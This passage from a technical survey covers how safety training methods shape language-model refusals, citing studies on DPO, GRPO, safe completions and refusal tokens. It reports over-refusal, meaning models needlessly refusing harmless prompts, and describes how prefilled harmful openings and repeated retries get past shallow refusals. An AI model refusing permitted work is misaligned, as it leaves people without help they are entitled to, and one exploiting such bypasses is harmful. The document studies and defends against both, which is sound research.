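| 8% | 1.2 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 12% | −3.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 60% | −56.0 | −0.6 | 0 |

A model that can only answer in full or refuse should answer a request with an 8% risk of harm and refuse one with a 12% risk, although the two requests are nearly the same. If it can also give a general explanation, it should do that in both cases.

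Real models often treat similar requests differently. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. The model fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) also reports that minor paraphrases can change a model's behaviour.

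### Refusing some of the time

Refusing a borderline request at random is not calibrated refusal. Suppose annotators disagree about a prompt, so 60% of the example responses refuse and 40% comply. SFT has the lowest loss when the model refuses with probability 0.6. Anyone who wants the answer can then simply ask again. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.6^{10} = 99.4\%$$

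A malicious user who keeps asking almost always gets the answer, while a well-meaning user who asks once usually gets a refusal. The 60% also measures how much the annotators disagreed, which may have little to do with how harmful the answer is.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests by giving it 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83.1% of the time, but its decision changed at least once on 32% of the prompts.

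Maximising reward instead pushes the model towards a consistent choice between answering and refusing. The best policy always picks whichever earns more on average, apart from the little randomness that a weak KL penalty leaves. Retrying then no longer helps a malicious user, but a small error in the reward can switch the model from always refusing to always answering.

Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning teaches a model to give partial help unless that behaviour appears in training. SFT needs examples of it, and reinforcement learning needs the model to try it and the scorer to reward it.

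### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Even when a model reliably refuses harmful requests, the refusal may depend almost entirely on how its response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training and found that their token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a response. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made a model with no safety training begin its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

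The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor, which leaves the model likely to continue a harmful response once it has started one. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

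Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write examples for SFT don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never samples a harmful opening, so it gets no feedback on what should follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the gradients of SFT and DPO are also very small at later tokens.

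However, changing the data can largely fix the problem without a new algorithm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The 42.1% figure fell to 2.8%, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The order of the data matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training with DPO in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100.

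Later training can also undo refusals. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a harmless summarisation dataset, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a modified loss that kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary chat preferences lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 6.8 points for a model whose last stage of pretraining had included safety data.

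### When DPO lowers the probability of both responses

DPO can reduce refusals even when every training pair favours the safer response. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference inside the brackets. Suppose the preferred response starts at 40% and the rejected one at 10%. If training lowers them to 20% and 0.1%, the difference grows from 0 to 3.9 and the loss falls. But all other responses together have gone from 50% to 79.9%, and the loss ignores what they contain. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that, from the same starting point, the loss is lowest when the rejected response is close to zero, almost regardless of the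 preferred one.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of the preferred response. They used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt and was trained to prefer a refusal to an answer. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

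The main cause was that the two responses were often too similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both were refusals. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

A simplified version of their theory explains why. Suppose the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is, with 3 for "No", 4 for "Never" and −3 for "Yes". When "No" is the preferred word and "Never" the rejected one, the update changes each word's score in proportion to its number times the difference between those two words' numbers, which is $3 - 4 = -1$. The scores of "No" and "Never" therefore fall by 3 and 4 units, while the score of "Yes" rises by 3. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but it has also become more likely to answer "Yes".

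Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the fall, but increased refusals less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses caused no displacement. The failure therefore comes from combining DPO's loss with pairs whose responses are too alike, and developers can prevent it by changing either one.

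Other researchers change the loss. The method in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reduces displacement but doesn't eliminate it. *Suan* (2026) adds a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference model. In its tests, DPO made models very safe but more likely to refuse harmless requests. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the responses, caused little over-refusal but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's safety without losing helpfulness.

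### Why a reward for safety alone favours refusal

Reinforcement learning can cause over-refusal when the reward measures only safety. Suppose a response earns 1 if the scorer labels it safe and 0 otherwise. If the scorer labels every refusal safe but only 97% of good answers to a harmless question, refusing earns 0.03 more on average than answering, even though the refusal is useless.

A more finely graded safety score doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because a refusal can still get the highest score. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on the estimated probability that a response was safe. The average length of its answers on a general test fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in another. With an added reward for helpfulness, the averages were 316 and 307. This suggests that training for safety alone made the model less helpful, though shorter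 answers are not necessarily refusals. A two-valued safety reward produced a less safe final model than the probability-based reward in only one of two runs.

Two-valued rewards can also leave a model too willing to comply. If only 1% of its responses to a harmful prompt are safe, 7.7% of GRPO groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses. As with rare abstentions, GRPO learns nothing from the other groups. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models kept giving unsafe responses to hard prompts and that those responses became more varied. They attribute the variety to the entropy bonus, which still rewards varied responses when the safety reward gives no learning signal.

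The Beacon method adds supervised training on safe responses to the harmful prompts. It also rewards helpfulness and honesty on harmless prompts, and applies a KL penalty only to those prompts. The measures for harmless prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look dangerous from 14.4% to 1.2%.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe response

OpenAI's *safe completions*, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, make partial help an explicit option. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

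$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes offering useful alternatives and clearly explaining a refusal. The made-up scores below are for a request that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
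| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the safety and helpfulness scores would give full instructions for a harmful request 1.0 and a bare refusal 1.1, so the reward would hardly distinguish them. If the scores are multiplied instead, dangerous help earns no reward, and a safe response earns more than a bare refusal if it is more helpful. A supervised stage first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, restricted help, and a refusal that suggests alternatives, so that reinforcement learning can compare examples of each.

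Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts where the user's intent was unclear. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the other model. On malicious prompts, it also scored more than a point higher out of four on an automatic measure of helpfulness. Part of that difference comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal that offers useful alternatives up to 3.

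The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, but its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so that training may explain only part of the gap.

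### Reasoning about the rules

The supervised stage builds on *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3. Developers give a model a prompt and the relevant safety rules, then record its reasoning about the rules and its answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules itself.

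Training a model to reason about rules helps only if the rules make the right distinctions. o3 was trained this way and still treated the two firework questions differently, because its rules required it to either comply or refuse. For safe completions, OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the main test is whether a response would make harm materially easier.

The reasoning may also have little effect on the decision. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer it has already reached. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded it for helpfulness.

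The models' scores, from 0 to 1, combine resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. Rewarding only the final answer gave a score of 0.892. Applying the sum of both rewards to the whole response gave 0.910, and applying each reward to its own part of the response gave 0.930. The gain is modest, and the model's reasoning may now contain harmful material that developers would have to keep from users.

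### An adjustable refusal threshold

A developer can also separate the decision to refuse from writing the response. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on responses that began with a special token meaning either "refuse" or "respond". When the model is in use, a program inserts the refusal token if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

Applying a threshold to the refusal token's probability solves most of the problem with the 60–40 examples. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, it produces the token every time. Developers can change the threshold without retraining, as with a threshold for abstention. But the probability still reflects how often the example responses refused, so it will be low for a dangerous request that annotators often answered. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal help,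 because developers can set a stricter threshold where mistakes do more harm.

The researchers tested several kinds of refusal, including refusals to answer questions with false premises. Even without a threshold, the tokens made the model more consistent, raising the share of prompts on which it made the same decision in all five samples from 81% to 87%. Needless refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, while refusals of unsafe requests stayed above 99%.

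The response doesn't always match its first token. The model answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal tokens, mostly by giving a disclaimer with its answer to a question about its opinions, and it refused after 46 of 323 response tokens. The method also puts the decision in the first token, so the rest of the response needs protection as well.

Better examples reduced over-refusal more than the tokens did. With roughly 10,000 examples of refusals in the training data, the rate of needless refusals was 31.8%. Adding about 1,000 harmless prompts that resembled the refused ones cut it to 18.2% without any special tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation. It finds that pretraining gives similar internal representations to harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, so training a model to refuse the harmful ones also makes it refuse the harmless ones.

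### Comparing the methods on the same models

Chen and colleagues tested several methods on the same models. The table shows harmful responses averaged over three benchmarks, and needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. DirectRefusal and ThinkSafe both use SFT, but DirectRefusal trains on plain refusals and ThinkSafe on safe reasoning that the model generated itself.

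| Method | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Qwen3-8B: needless refusals | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal (SFT) | 18.1% | 37.6% | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT) | 5.6% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.6% |
| DPO | 23.2% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
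| SFT, then GRPO | 16.1% | 1.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Beacon | 2.1% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

The two SFT methods differ from each other far more than DPO differs from GRPO. GRPO caused almost no over-refusal in one model and a lot in the other. The algorithm alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well calibrated a model's refusals will be.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals, and reinforcement learning without reasoning still beat SFT with reasoning. But ThinkSafe's results on Qwen3-8B show that SFT can do better than GRPO when its training examples are good enough.

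DPO's effect after SFT also varies. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa-language model refused every harmful prompt after SFT but also 40.5% of harmless ones. DPO cut needless refusals to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. That is a real improvement in judgement. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO mostly changed how often models refused overall:

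| Model | Harmful prompts refused, SFT | Same, after DPO | Harmless prompts refused, SFT | Same, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |

Llama refused more of everything and Qwen refused less of everything. In both, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank slightly.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because measurements of over-refusal can differ widely. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on XSTest after training with two supervised methods. It reports needless refusal rates of 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1. Chen and colleagues report 0.0% and 2.4% for the same methods on what appears to be the same base model. Differences in training details, prompts or the judge could contribute.

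A refusal rate also doesn't measure partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave language models biology research prompts and found that some with similar refusal rates behaved very differently on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. DeepSeek R1 never refused these outright, but it sometimes left out part of what the user asked for. To tell whether such a response is a good compromise, evaluators have to judge how much it would help a legitimate researcher separately from how much it would help someone planning harm.
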